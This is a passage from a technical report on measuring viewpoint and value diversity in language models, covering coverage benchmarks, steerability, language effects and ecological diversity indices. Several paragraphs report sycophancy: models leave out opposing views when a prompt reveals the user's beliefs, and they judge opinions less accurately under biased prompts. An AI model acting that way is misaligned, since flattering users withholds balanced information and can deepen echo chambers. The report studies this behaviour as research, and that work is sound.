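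The models covered fewer viewpoints when the prompt revealed what the user believed, and they left out opposing views in particular. A biased prompt also made GPT-4.1 worse at judging other people's opinions. In a check that Mundada and colleagues describe in their replies to peer reviewers, the model had to say which of two opinions had received more votes in the personal-conflict threads. It was right 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% with a biased one.

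Pooling answers across users hides the effect of this kind of agreement, known as sycophancy. Suppose every model echoes whatever its user believes. The pooled answers then cover every viewpoint, but each user meets only their own, even after switching models. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be pluralistic across the population and still collapse into agreement in a single conversation. Typical coverage should therefore be measured with prompts that resemble real ones, including the proportion that reveal an opinion. If coverage is 0.4 for neutral questions and 0.2 for those that reveal an opinion, and half of all questions reveal one, typical coverage is 0.3.

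Models cover more viewpoints when users ask for them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) scored a small Qwen model on how well its responses matched a reference list of perspectives. The model averaged 16.6 out of 100 with an ordinary prompt and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training that rewarded coverage, it scored 46.7 without being asked. Developers can therefore raise a model's score considerably through training, but only against the list of perspectives used in that training.

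Measured coverage also depends on how many responses an analyst examines. One of the PLURALEVAL reviewers objected that the main experiment counts viewpoints across several responses to the same prompt, whereas a user normally reads one. This is the distinction between pooled and typical coverage, applied to a single model. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) had models write hundreds of reviews of the same books and compared them with reviews by Goodreads users. Some models came close to covering the full range of points that human reviewers raise, but the rarer points appeared far less often than in the human reviews. Someone who read only one generated review would probably miss these rarer points, even though most of them appear somewhere in the full set.

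### Who decides what is reasonable

OvertonBench defines the Overton window as whatever its participants believed. The researchers chose questions that depend on values rather than facts, but they did not screen the viewpoints for evidence or plausibility. This keeps a panel of experts or the researchers from declaring an opinion unreasonable, and it also lets very small groups influence the score.

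On the question about gay conversion, for example, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.15, but those two accounted for 82% of the participants. o4-mini covered five, for a coverage of 0.38, but its prevalence-weighted coverage was only 0.87. The difference of five percentage points is about three people out of 60, yet the unweighted measure makes o4-mini look more than twice as pluralistic as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

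Critics of balanced journalism use the term "false balance" for giving a marginal or discredited position the same standing as a well-supported one. An unweighted coverage score rewards this because each additional viewpoint adds the same amount. Weighting viewpoints by prevalence removes most of the reward for including marginal views, but it still rewards including popular errors. If a fifth of the public believed that a safe vaccine caused infertility, that belief would qualify as reasonable under the second half of Sorensen and colleagues' definition.

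The best reply to this objection is that a response can represent a view without endorsing it, for example by giving people's reasons for fearing the vaccine and then the trial results. But such a response might not count as covering the view, since the people who hold it would have to rate the response 4 or more just after reading that they are mistaken. Restricting the test to questions of value helps only partly, because views about tariffs, for instance, depend on beliefs about who pays them.

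Coverage doesn't measure accuracy. Participants rated whether a response represented their perspective, so gun owners could give the top rating to a response that cited an invented statistic about burglaries. If every model covered every viewpoint this way, pooled and typical coverage would both be perfect, but everyone would be misinformed. Coverage scores are safest to read alongside a separate fact-check.

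The window also covers only one country, because all the participants lived in the United States and spoke English. A question about Second Amendment rights hardly makes sense elsewhere, and even one that does, such as whether women should mostly be homemakers, would probably divide people differently in Egypt. The pooled score of 0.687 therefore describes how well eight models cover American opinion, and the score for another country could be much lower. PLURALEVAL has a similar limitation, because its viewpoints come from Reddit users, who are disproportionately male. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveyed the field and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met its criteria for a clearly defined human reference group, none of which compared countries or subgroups.

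### Replacing human raters with a model

Recruiting a thousand people for every new model is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written answer and their ratings of other responses, and asked it to predict how the participant would rate a new one. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between model scores based on these predictions and scores based on human ratings.

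That figure overstates how well the judge matches people. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, so each ranking behind the 0.88 still used human ratings for seven of the eight models. Ranking all eight by the judge's scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because people placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet seventh on the political questions and the judge placed it first. The judge's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from assuming that a participant would give the new response the average of their other ratings.

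Judge models also have more specific weaknesses. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. For example, a reply might concede that guns deter some burglars before arguing that the deaths outweigh the benefit. A judge that mistook the concession for a separate position would count a viewpoint that the reply mentioned only to dismiss.

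PLURALEVAL's judge, which decides whether a response contains a given opinion, agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test cases, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Most of its errors were too lenient: it counted an opinion as present when the response expressed a subtly different one on the same topic. Mundada and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the judge is lenient with all of them. That holds only if the judge makes the same number of false matches for every model, and it probably makes more on long replies that touch on many topics. Leniency also inflates pooled coverage more than typical coverage, since one false match for any model is enough to count a viewpoint as covered in the pool.

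For newer models, the OvertonBench judge is the only source of scores. On the political questions, it gave xAI's Grok-4 a coverage of 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. The 0.02 difference between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 is much smaller than the judge's error of 0.10 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it isn't evidence that either model covers more viewpoints. Gemini 3 Pro's lower score may be real, but human raters would have to confirm it.

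## Measuring how far users can steer models to other values

Survey and coverage scores mostly describe default behaviour, but a user can also ask a model for a particular viewpoint. Ten models might all oppose the death penalty when asked about it neutrally, and all write a persuasive case for it on request. Their between-model diversity on this question is zero, yet a user can get at least two positions from any one of them.

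Anyone measuring value diversity has to specify whether they count what models say by default or what users can get them to say. The second depends on steerability, which is how closely instructions or context can make a model match a stated viewpoint. Sorensen and colleagues require the match to be faithful, so an answer written from a devout person's viewpoint doesn't count if no devout person would recognise it as their own.

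### Steering towards a group's opinions

Santurkar and colleagues turned this idea into a score using the OpinionQA survey questions. They described a demographic group to the model in three ways. One prompt gave the group as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, another gave it in a short written biography, and the third told the model to pretend to be a member. For each question, they calculated how well the model's opinion distribution under each prompt matched the group's, kept the best of the three results, and averaged these over all the questions:

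Steerability(M, G; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ max A(M(q; c), G(q))

Here M(q; c) is model M's opinion distribution on question q under prompt form c, G(q) is the group's distribution, and A is the alignment measure from the survey section. The maximum is over the three prompt forms, so a question about gun laws with alignments of 0.74, 0.81 and 0.69 contributes 0.81.

The researchers tried to steer their nine models towards 22 groups, including Republicans and Jewish Americans, on 500 contentious questions. All but one generally moved closer to the groups, but only modestly. Alignment tended to rise by a similar amount for every group, so the groups a model represented worst by default usually remained so after steering.

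Even the modest gains may come partly from the scoring, because Santurkar and colleagues compared a best-of-three steered score with a default score from one prompt. If the alignment under each prompt form were independently either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability, for reasons unrelated to the group, a single form would average 0.70. The best of three would average 0.775, because all three would come out at 0.6 only one time in eight. Users also can't choose the best form for each question, since that requires knowing how the group answered.

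A model can have a high alignment score with two opposed groups without treating them differently. If Democrats and Republicans are 0.3 apart on a set of questions, a model that always answers halfway between them has an alignment score of 0.85 with both, even if it ignores the prompt. Steering one model towards each group and calculating the distance between the two sets of answers is a more informative measure of diversity. A distance near 0.3 would suggest that the model reproduces the disagreement, while a distance near zero would mean that it gives nearly the same answers for both groups.

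### Steering by language

Users can also shift a model's answers by writing in another language. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested this with eight languages and ten countries, comparing prompts in English with prompts in each country's own language. They did so under three conditions: no steering, an instruction to answer as someone from the country, and that instruction plus five real answers from people there. Using the country's language improved alignment in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and condition. The table gives the average alignment of the eight models with two of the countries.

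| Steering | China, prompt in English | China, prompt in Chinese | Germany, prompt in English | Germany, prompt in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and five real examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

On average, switching language had about the same effect as a persona instruction in English, and the two effects were roughly additive. For China, each alone raised alignment by about 0.024, and together they raised it by 0.047. These gains are small, since a gain of 0.024 on a question with four options is equivalent to moving 7% of the probability by one option.

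The models also differ in ways the averages don't show. GPT-5 gained 0.061 for China from the English persona but only 0.025 from the switch to Chinese, and for Germany the switch to German made no real difference. Switching languages may therefore steer some newer models less than the table suggests.

These models were forecasting public opinion, so the gains don't show that a chatbot expresses more Chinese opinions to someone who writes in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary replies and found that models leaned towards secular values and self-expression in English, and less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional values and an emphasis on security.

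Someone who writes in Hindi usually isn't asking for a particular viewpoint, so the model's replies in Hindi are still default behaviour. They make answers more diverse worldwide, but they give little extra choice to a person who speaks only one language.

### Steering towards a value, or from examples

A group label combines many opinions, so newer tests try to steer models more precisely. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 32 values, rights and duties. They told each model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of these, then gave it 500 prompts from five existing datasets. The steering gain is the change in how strongly the response expresses the value, relative to the model's default response.

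That strength is difficult to measure. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. The researchers instead had Google's Gemma 3 rank each response among five reference texts of known strength, and repeated the ranking three times with different reference texts. Ranking reduced the disagreement to 29%, which is still high enough to make small differences between models unreliable.

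The models fell into three groups:

| Response to steering | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak | Claude 4 Sonnet, Phi-4 |
| Moderate | GPT-4.1, gpt-oss, Qwen3, Mistral 3.1 |
| Strong | Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, GLM-4 |

Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 hardly changed when prompted to reject benevolence or universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone), while the most steerable models changed a lot. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemma 3 was both the judge and one of the models that scored well. Still, the results suggest that two models with similar defaults can be steered to quite different ranges of values.

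Some values were also harder to move than others. Conformity barely changed in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when the prompt favoured them but were hard to lower. Security mostly fell, probably because the models already endorsed it so strongly that it had little room to rise. A single steerability score would average out these differences and hide which viewpoints users can't reach.

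People hold several values at once, but the models handled combinations poorly. When Kim and colleagues specified five values at different strengths in the prompt, the value specified as strongest dominated the response. When instructed to reject a value, the models usually expressed it less strongly but didn't oppose it. Someone who cares intensely about equality but is suspicious of charity might get an answer that reflects their concern for equality but is only less enthusiastic about charity.

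A user can show the model examples of a viewpoint instead of describing it. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 90 tasks that test whether a model can learn from such examples. In one, the model is given up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and has to predict the next. The researchers compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers train further to follow requests. They used models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

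Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two, so the models hadn't lost a general ability to learn from examples. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may give models strong priors that a few examples can't override.

Accuracy alone understates the effect of instruction tuning. On the World Values Survey task, the pretrained Gemma model predicted 42.1% of answers correctly and the instruction-tuned one 40.4%. But the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 percentage points to 22, because the instruction-tuned model was far too confident in its guesses.

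The models showed the same overconfidence on a test of distributional alignment, where they had to reproduce how a whole population answers. *Spectrum Tuning* gave each model a description of a setting and a question, then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answer probabilities and the target distribution. Instruction-tuned models were further from the target than pretrained ones in 20 of 21 comparisons. On survey questions from many countries, the divergence was 0.094 for pretrained Gemma and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned version.

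Developers may be able to reverse some of this. Spectrum Tuning, the training method the paper is named after, gives a pretrained model a task description and many examples from the same source, and trains it to predict each example. On datasets not used in training, the tuned model matched populations better than the pretrained model in ten of 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. It improved less at learning from an individual's examples, with accuracy rising in three of 15 comparisons, falling in two and staying the same in ten. The results show what is possible but don't describe the chatbots people use, because these are small open models and the method doesn't train them for chat.

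### Asking one model for several values

Zhang and colleagues tested a request that users can make without knowing which alternative values to ask for. They first sampled four responses to each prompt in the usual way and recorded how often at least one expressed a given value. They then asked the same models to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". The share of prompts with at least one response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. For survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, it rose from 30% to 53%.

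The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Ordinary samples are independent, so the second response is as likely as the first to be secular. If every prompt had the same chance of producing a traditional response, a 15% chance of at least one in four would mean a chance of about 4% per sample. A 60% chance of at least one would then take about 23 independent samples instead of four responses.

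Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned about a wide range of values but express only a narrow range by default. The new request didn't change the models' weights or mention religion, tradition or security. To respond as they did, the models must already have been able to write traditional replies and distinguish them from secular ones. By contrast, raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, did not reliably broaden the values expressed.

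Even with the new request, 40% of prompts produced no traditional response, so the result doesn't mean that the models know every viewpoint well. GPT-4o classified the responses, and its accuracy on examples with known labels ranged from 80% to 91%, depending on the language and the value. A reply can also mention faith and count as traditional without sounding right to a religious reader.

A further experiment suggests that the varied responses carried useful information. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on choices among these responses, a judge preferred the tuned models to the originals on the target value about 70% to 90% of the time. Training on ordinary samples left the figure close to 50%, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Asking one model to vary its answers may therefore be a better way to find other values than asking many models the same question.

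### How much steering changes what users meet

What users could obtain affects exposure only if they ask for it. If s is the share of conversations that users steer, then

Opinions users meet = (1 − s) × default + s × steered mix

Suppose that 80% of default answers agree with a proposed tax on sugary drinks, while steered answers are evenly split. If users steer 10% of conversations, overall agreement falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. The chance that two randomly chosen answers disagree rises only from 32% to 35%. Users would have to steer a third of all conversations to bring agreement down to 70%.

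The steered mix consists of the answers models give, which may differ from the answers users request. Suppose half of the steered conversations ask for agreement and half for disagreement, but the models comply with only 60% of the requests for disagreement and agree with the tax in the other 40%. Then 70% of steered answers agree with the tax, as do 79% of all the answers users see. Steering can also reduce diversity. If most people who steer want the majority position and 95% of steered answers agree with the tax, overall agreement rises to 81.5%.

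The experiments above can't measure s, because researchers wrote the prompts. Estimating it requires records of real conversations and a rule for what counts as steering. Counting every account with custom instructions or a persona would include people who only want shorter answers or jokes in a pirate's voice. Counting only explicit requests for a viewpoint would miss the effects of memory. If a chatbot remembers that a user attends church and adjusts its advice on marriage, the user gets a non-default answer without asking for one in that conversation.

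The result depends heavily on s. In the sugar-tax example, agreement is 79.7% if users steer 1% of conversations and 65% if they steer half. An analyst without a good estimate of s can report results for several values, to show at least how common steering would have to be to change the conclusion. The overall figure is also a poor guide to what individuals see, since people who never steer still see 80% agreement however many others steer.

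### Whether steered answers add real diversity

Steered answers may caricature the people they are supposed to represent. Sorensen and colleagues warned in their 2024 roadmap that broad labels can stereotype groups and hide the differences within them. Caricature also inflates a diversity score. If 70% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, the distance between them is 0.3. A model that always supports the policy when speaking for the first group and always opposes it when speaking for the second produces a distance of 1, more than three times the distance between the actual groups.

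More detailed descriptions may help. Kim and colleagues used 5% of the OpinionQA data to estimate how strongly each of 22 groups expresses various values, and put these profiles into the prompt. Phi-4's average accuracy in predicting a group's most likely answer rose to 55.7%, from 51.2% when the prompt only named the group. Two other models improved by about 2.5 percentage points. Phi-4 gained 13 points on religious groups but lost three on regional ones. This test can't detect caricature, because a model that gives every member of a group the majority opinion gets a perfect score.

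Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, offers better evidence by modelling individuals. He inferred a written description of each person's values from examples of their judgements, and the descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the examples. Grouping people by these descriptions predicted their judgements far better than dividing them into the same number of demographic groups. Much of the caricature may therefore come from using demographic labels as a substitute for values, which researchers can avoid. The overconfidence of instruction-tuned models is a separate cause that better descriptions won't necessarily remove.

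Another objection is that developers decide how far users can steer. Sorensen and colleagues accept that some limits are necessary, for example on hate speech, but argue that users should be able to steer models to many viewpoints within an acceptable range. A limit matters most to diversity if every developer imposes it. If Claude won't argue against universalism but Grok will, a user can switch to Grok. If both refuse, making them more steerable on other topics won't help. Analysts should therefore record which viewpoints no model will express, as well as each model's average steerability.

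Open models partly avoid these limits, but developers of proprietary models often withhold the pretrained versions, which tend to be easier to steer. *Spectrum Tuning* asks, but does not answer, whether companies can offer very steerable models while keeping their safety constraints.

The most serious objection is that personalisation may be flattery rather than diversity. Santurkar and colleagues warn that steerability could create echo chambers and increase polarisation. This concern is realistic because models already tend to leave out opposing views when a prompt reveals what the user believes. The formula above wouldn't measure that omission.

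A model can adapt to a user's values and still disagree with the user. A Catholic who asks for advice in keeping with church teaching may not welcome hearing that the church opposes the fertility treatment she hoped to have, even though that answer reflects her values. Researchers could test for this by giving a model a user's values and a plan that conflicts with them, then checking whether the model points out the conflict. They could also separate requests for the user's own viewpoint from requests for someone else's. A conservative who asks for the best progressive case sees a wider range of views through steering, while one who always asks for the conservative case sees a narrower range, even if their requests balance out in the population average.

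## Combining differences between models into one diversity score

Whichever test researchers use, they get a distance between each pair of models. Six models make 15 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so researchers usually condense the distances into one score. Most of the formulas come from ecology, where they combine how common each species is with how much the species differ. To apply them to AI, researchers treat each model as a species and replace its abundance with a weight they choose.

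In an example market of six models, four come from developer A and one each from B and C. The distance between two models ranges from 0, if they always answer alike, to 1, if they differ as much as the test allows.

| Distance between different models | A's models | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's models | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B's model | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |
| C's model | 0.8 | 0.7 | – |

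A's four models are near-copies of one another, B's one model is fairly similar to them, and C's one model is far from the other five. For now, each model has a weight of 1/6.

### Average distance and Rao's quadratic entropy

The simplest score is the mean pairwise distance. The six pairs among A's models contribute 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. The four A-B pairs contribute 1.2, the four A-C pairs 3.2, and the B-C pair 0.7. The total is 5.7, and dividing it by the 15 pairs gives 0.38.

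This average weights all models equally, so a model that almost nobody uses counts as much as the market leader. It also falls when a developer releases another near-copy of its existing models. If A added a fifth model at a distance of 0.1 from each of its other four, the average would drop to 0.34, although users would have lost nothing.

Rao's quadratic entropy, usually written Q, includes the weights:

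Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the weight of model i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the sums run over all the models. As Eguchi (2024) explains in *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions*, Q is the expected difference between two random draws. The same model can come up twice, in which case the distance is zero. In the example, each pair appears twice in the double sum with a weight of 1/36, so

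Q = 2 × 5.7 / 36 = 0.317

Rare models have little effect on Q. If 99% of the weight goes to identical models and 1% to a model 0.8 away from them, Q is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.016. Duplicates don't change Q if they split the original's weight with it. But if every model on the list gets equal weight, adding a copy reduces the weight of all the others, and Q falls just as the mean pairwise distance does.

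### Turning the score into an effective number

Q is hard to interpret because it levels off. Two equally weighted, completely different models give a Q of 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875, so doubling the number of models adds less to the score each time. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argued that indices of this kind are not diversities, and that ecologists should convert them to an effective number of species. For models, the effective number is how many equally weighted, completely different models would give the same score, which is two, four and eight in the examples above.

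Hill numbers are the standard effective numbers when similarity is ignored:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The analyst chooses the order q, which sets how much rare models count. At order 0, D is the number of models. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), which weights each model in proportion to its share. At order 2, D is 1/Σ pᵢ², the same as 10,000 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. As q grows without limit, D approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

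The same change can look like a gain or a loss in diversity, depending on the order. Suppose three models have shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, and then the smallest disappears, leaving the other two with 70% and 30%.

| Order | Shares of 90%, 9% and 1% | Shares of 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.72 |
| No limit | 1.11 | 1.43 |

Diversity falls at order 0 because there is one fewer model, but rises at the other orders in the table because the market leader is less dominant. *The maximum entropy of a metric space* (2019) describes the same pattern in communities that lose rare species while the remaining species become more balanced.

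Hill numbers can be meaningfully compared as ratios. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses the Hill number of order 1 to compare how varied the factual claims of 27 models were, and notes that a model with double the score is effectively twice as diverse. The drawback is that Hill numbers treat any two models as completely different. The six models in the example have a Hill number of 6 at every order, and would even if they gave identical answers.

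Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, added similarity to the formula:

D = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ)^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

Here zᵢⱼ is the similarity of models i and j, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The inner sum is the average similarity between model i and a model drawn at random from the market, so a model with many near-copies adds less to the score. If all distinct models have similarity 0, the score equals the ordinary Hill number.

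At order 2 the formula reduces to 1 divided by the average similarity of two random draws. If similarity is one minus distance, the average similarity is 1 − Q, which gives

D = 1/(1 − Q) = 1/(1 − 0.317) = 1.46

The market has six models but is only as diverse as one with 1.46 equally weighted, completely different models. If the distances are rates of disagreement, someone who repeatedly picks two models at random and asks them both a question would need an average of 1.46 tries to find a pair that agrees.

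### What 1.46 should be compared with

On many tests, the six models on sale can't reach an effective number of 6. Suppose the distances are Wasserstein distances from an opinion survey, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each question has an ordered scale with only two ends, so three models can't all be at the maximum distance from each other. The market is most divided when half the weight is at each end of every scale. Q is then 0.5 and the effective number is 2, however many models there are. A market that scores 1.46 therefore looks much less uniform when compared with a maximum of 2 than with a maximum of 6. With Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ignores order, the maximum on a question with five options is 5.

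The score also depends on how distance is converted to similarity. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* gives two common choices for a distance d, 1 − d and e^(−d). *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity* adds a scaling factor u to the exponential, so that similarity is e^(−ud). The six models have an effective number of 1.32 when u is 1 and 2.36 when u is 5. By changing u, an analyst could get almost any result between 1 and 6 from the same distances. One minus distance is easier to defend because it has no factor to adjust.

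Another family of scores ignores how large the distances are. *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* defines the effective number of "equally distinct" species, where the distance between them can be any constant. Six equally weighted models that are all 0.1 apart would score 6, while their Leinster-Cobbold number would be 1.09. The paper recovers the missing information by multiplying its number by Q. For a study of monoculture, the Leinster-Cobbold number is the better headline score, because six models that barely differ should not score the same as six that disagree about everything.

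### The Vendi score

Machine-learning researchers often use a different effective number, which Friedman and Dieng (2023) introduced in *The Vendi Score*. It starts from the same table of similarities, with every entry divided by the number of models. The next step is to calculate the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation lies along each of several independent directions. These add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the Hill formula:

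Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues. For the six models they are 0.727, 0.159, 0.063 and three of 0.017, and the score is 2.47. The formula only works if no eigenvalue is negative, which one minus distance doesn't guarantee, so an analyst has to check.

The Vendi score is higher than 1.46 partly because it uses order 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extends it to other orders. At order 2, it equals 1 divided by the average squared similarity of two random draws. Squaring turns a similarity of 0.7 into 0.49, so moderately similar models count as more distinct. The six models score 1.79 at order 2.

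The main reason to use the Vendi score is that it depends on how models combine opinions. For example, suppose two markets each have four models with positions on abortion and taxes, and the distance between two models is 0.5 for each issue on which they disagree. In the first market, two models are progressive on both issues and two are conservative on both. In the second, each model has a different combination of positions, so a user can find one that is conservative on abortion and progressive on taxes. Q is 0.5 and the Leinster-Cobbold number is 2 in both markets, but the Vendi score is 2 in the first and 2.83 in the second. Friedman and Dieng criticise average dissimilarity and the Leinster-Cobbold formula for failing to capture this difference.

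Vendi scores are also more sensitive to small differences between near-copies. The table shows how each score changes when A adds a fifth model and all seven models get equal weight, and how it changes when A's original four become identical.

| Score | Original six models | A adds a fifth near-copy | A's four become identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Rao's Q | 0.317 | 0.294 | 0.283 |
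| Hill number, order 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Leinster-Cobbold number, order 2 | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Vendi score, order 1 | 2.47 | 2.44 | 1.98 |

The gaps of 0.1 between A's models add about 0.5 to the Vendi score but only 0.07 to the Leinster-Cobbold number. The Vendi score's sensitivity to small gaps is a serious weakness when those gaps could be noise. As the survey section showed, two copies of one model can appear 0.13 apart after 20 answers each.

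Like a Hill number of order 1, the Vendi score undercounts rare models. In one of Pasarkar and Dieng's tests, a collection with four kinds of item scored only about 3 because one kind was rare. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for detecting rare items. A low order is better for checking whether minority values are available anywhere, and order 2 is better for measuring what a typical user encounters.

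These choices change conclusions in practice. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models for opinions on 100 questions, with and without detailed personas, in three formats. Personas increased mean pairwise distance by similar amounts in all three formats (11.5% to 13.6%). But they increased the number of distinct opinion clusters by 82% when a model answered follow-up questions, and by only 15% when several personas held a group discussion.

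### Separating variation within and between models

So far each model has had one fixed profile, but most models vary their answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, give formulas that divide the total variation into a part within models and a part between them. Each answer becomes a list of numbers, or vector, of length 1. For free text, an embedding model produces the vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. With M models and N answers from each,

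Within-model: Q_α = (1/MN) Σ ‖x − μₘ‖²

Between-model: Q_β = (1/M) Σ ‖μₘ − μ‖²

Pooled: Q_γ = (1/MN) Σ ‖x − μ‖²

where x is an answer, μₘ is the average of the answers from model m, and μ is the average of all the answers. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The sums for Q_α and Q_γ run over all the answers, and the sum for Q_β over the models. If every model supplies the same number of answers, then

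Q_γ = Q_α + Q_β

For example, if the answers are yes or no, a "yes" becomes the vector (1, 0) and a "no" becomes (0, 1), so Q_γ is the chance that two random answers differ. The table uses the ten models from the start of the report, which argue for or against lowering the voting age, and adds a mixed market.

| Market | Within-model | Between-model | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model argues each side half the time | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
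| Five models argue for the change 80% of the time, five 20% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Five models always argue for it, five always against | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pooled figure is the same throughout, and only the split tells the three markets apart.

The between-model figure uses squared differences, so it is not interchangeable with a Q calculated from survey distances. In the mixed market, models from opposite camps are 0.6 apart on the survey measure, and two random draws come from opposite camps half the time. Q is therefore 0.30, while the between-model figure is 0.18.

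Free text is harder to score because embeddings respond to wording as well as opinion. Suppose all ten models always support votes at 16, but each words its case differently every time, sometimes starting with taxes and sometimes with schools. If the average answer is the same for every model, all the variation is within models. If a new system prompt meant to produce livelier prose then raises Q_α from 0.20 to 0.35, Q_γ also rises from 0.20 to 0.35, while Q_β stays at zero. The pooled score rises by three-quarters even though every model still supports votes at 16. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked 15 models for more original metaphors. Within-model and pooled diversity rose, but the models' typical answers were about as far apart as before.

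Yao reduces the effect of wording by having a model extract the separate opinions from each reply before comparing them. Extraction removes greetings, hedges and factual background, but two phrasings of the same opinion can still have slightly different embeddings.

Researchers also need to state which version of Q_β they use. In their charts, Schaeffer and colleagues rescale each model's average answer to length 1 before comparing the averages. This measures whether the averages point in the same direction, regardless of how much each model varies, but Q_α and Q_β no longer add up exactly to Q_γ. For their original metaphor prompt, Q_α was 0.191 and the rescaled Q_β was 0.184, which sum to 0.375, but Q_γ was 0.341. Subtracting Q_α from Q_γ gives the unscaled Q_β, 0.150.

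### How one score can mislead

Averaging each model's answers over all the questions before comparing the models can hide disagreement. Suppose one model takes the conservative side on every immigration question and the progressive side on every tax question, and another does the reverse. If the survey has equal numbers of immigration and tax questions, both models' averages are exactly in the middle, and the distance between them is zero. Comparing the models on each question and then averaging the distances gives 1, because they disagree on every question. A position on a political compass is also an average over questions, so two models at the same point may disagree about many of the test's propositions.

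Even if the distances are right, a single score doesn't show how the models are arranged. In the six-model example, Q is 0.317 because C's model is far from the other five, which are fairly close together. A second market with six models all 0.38 apart would have the same Q and the same effective number, 1.46. A user who dislikes A's default answers has one real alternative in the first market and five moderate ones in the second. If C withdrew its model, Q would fall to 0.144 in the first market but only to 0.304 in the second.

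Calculating the Leinster-Cobbold number at several orders reveals some of this. For the evenly spaced models, it is 1.46 at every order. For the original six, it falls from 1.59 at order 0 to 1.30 as the order approaches infinity, because low orders give the unusual model more weight. The decline shows that the models are unevenly spaced, but not which one is the outlier.

### What to report beside the score

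The distance table is the most useful addition, because readers can use it to spot the outlier, apply their own weights and recalculate Q. For a market with many models, the researcher can publish the full table as data and print a smaller one that groups similar models.

The overall score should be reported alongside the scores for each topic. Six models might have a Q of 0.05 on trade and 0.45 on religion, and the average of 0.25 would hide that difference. Averaging effective numbers also gives a different result from averaging Q and then converting. If Q is 0 on one topic and 0.5 on another, the effective numbers are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, but the average Q of 0.25 converts to about 1.33.

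A score should also have an interval that reflects the choice of questions. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws as many questions as the survey has, at random and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. After a thousand or more such draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Wright and colleagues resampled their 155 topics this way. If Q varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, a survey of 100 questions has a standard error of 0.02, and the interval for the example runs from about 0.28 to 0.36. When several questions cover one topic, resampling whole topics is safer, because models tend to answer related questions in related ways.

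The bootstrap doesn't correct for noise that makes every distance too large. Yao checked for this noise by splitting the answers from a single condition into random halves and comparing them as if they came from different sources. About 30% of the opinion clusters in one half had no close match in the other, and Yao subtracted this share from the later comparisons.

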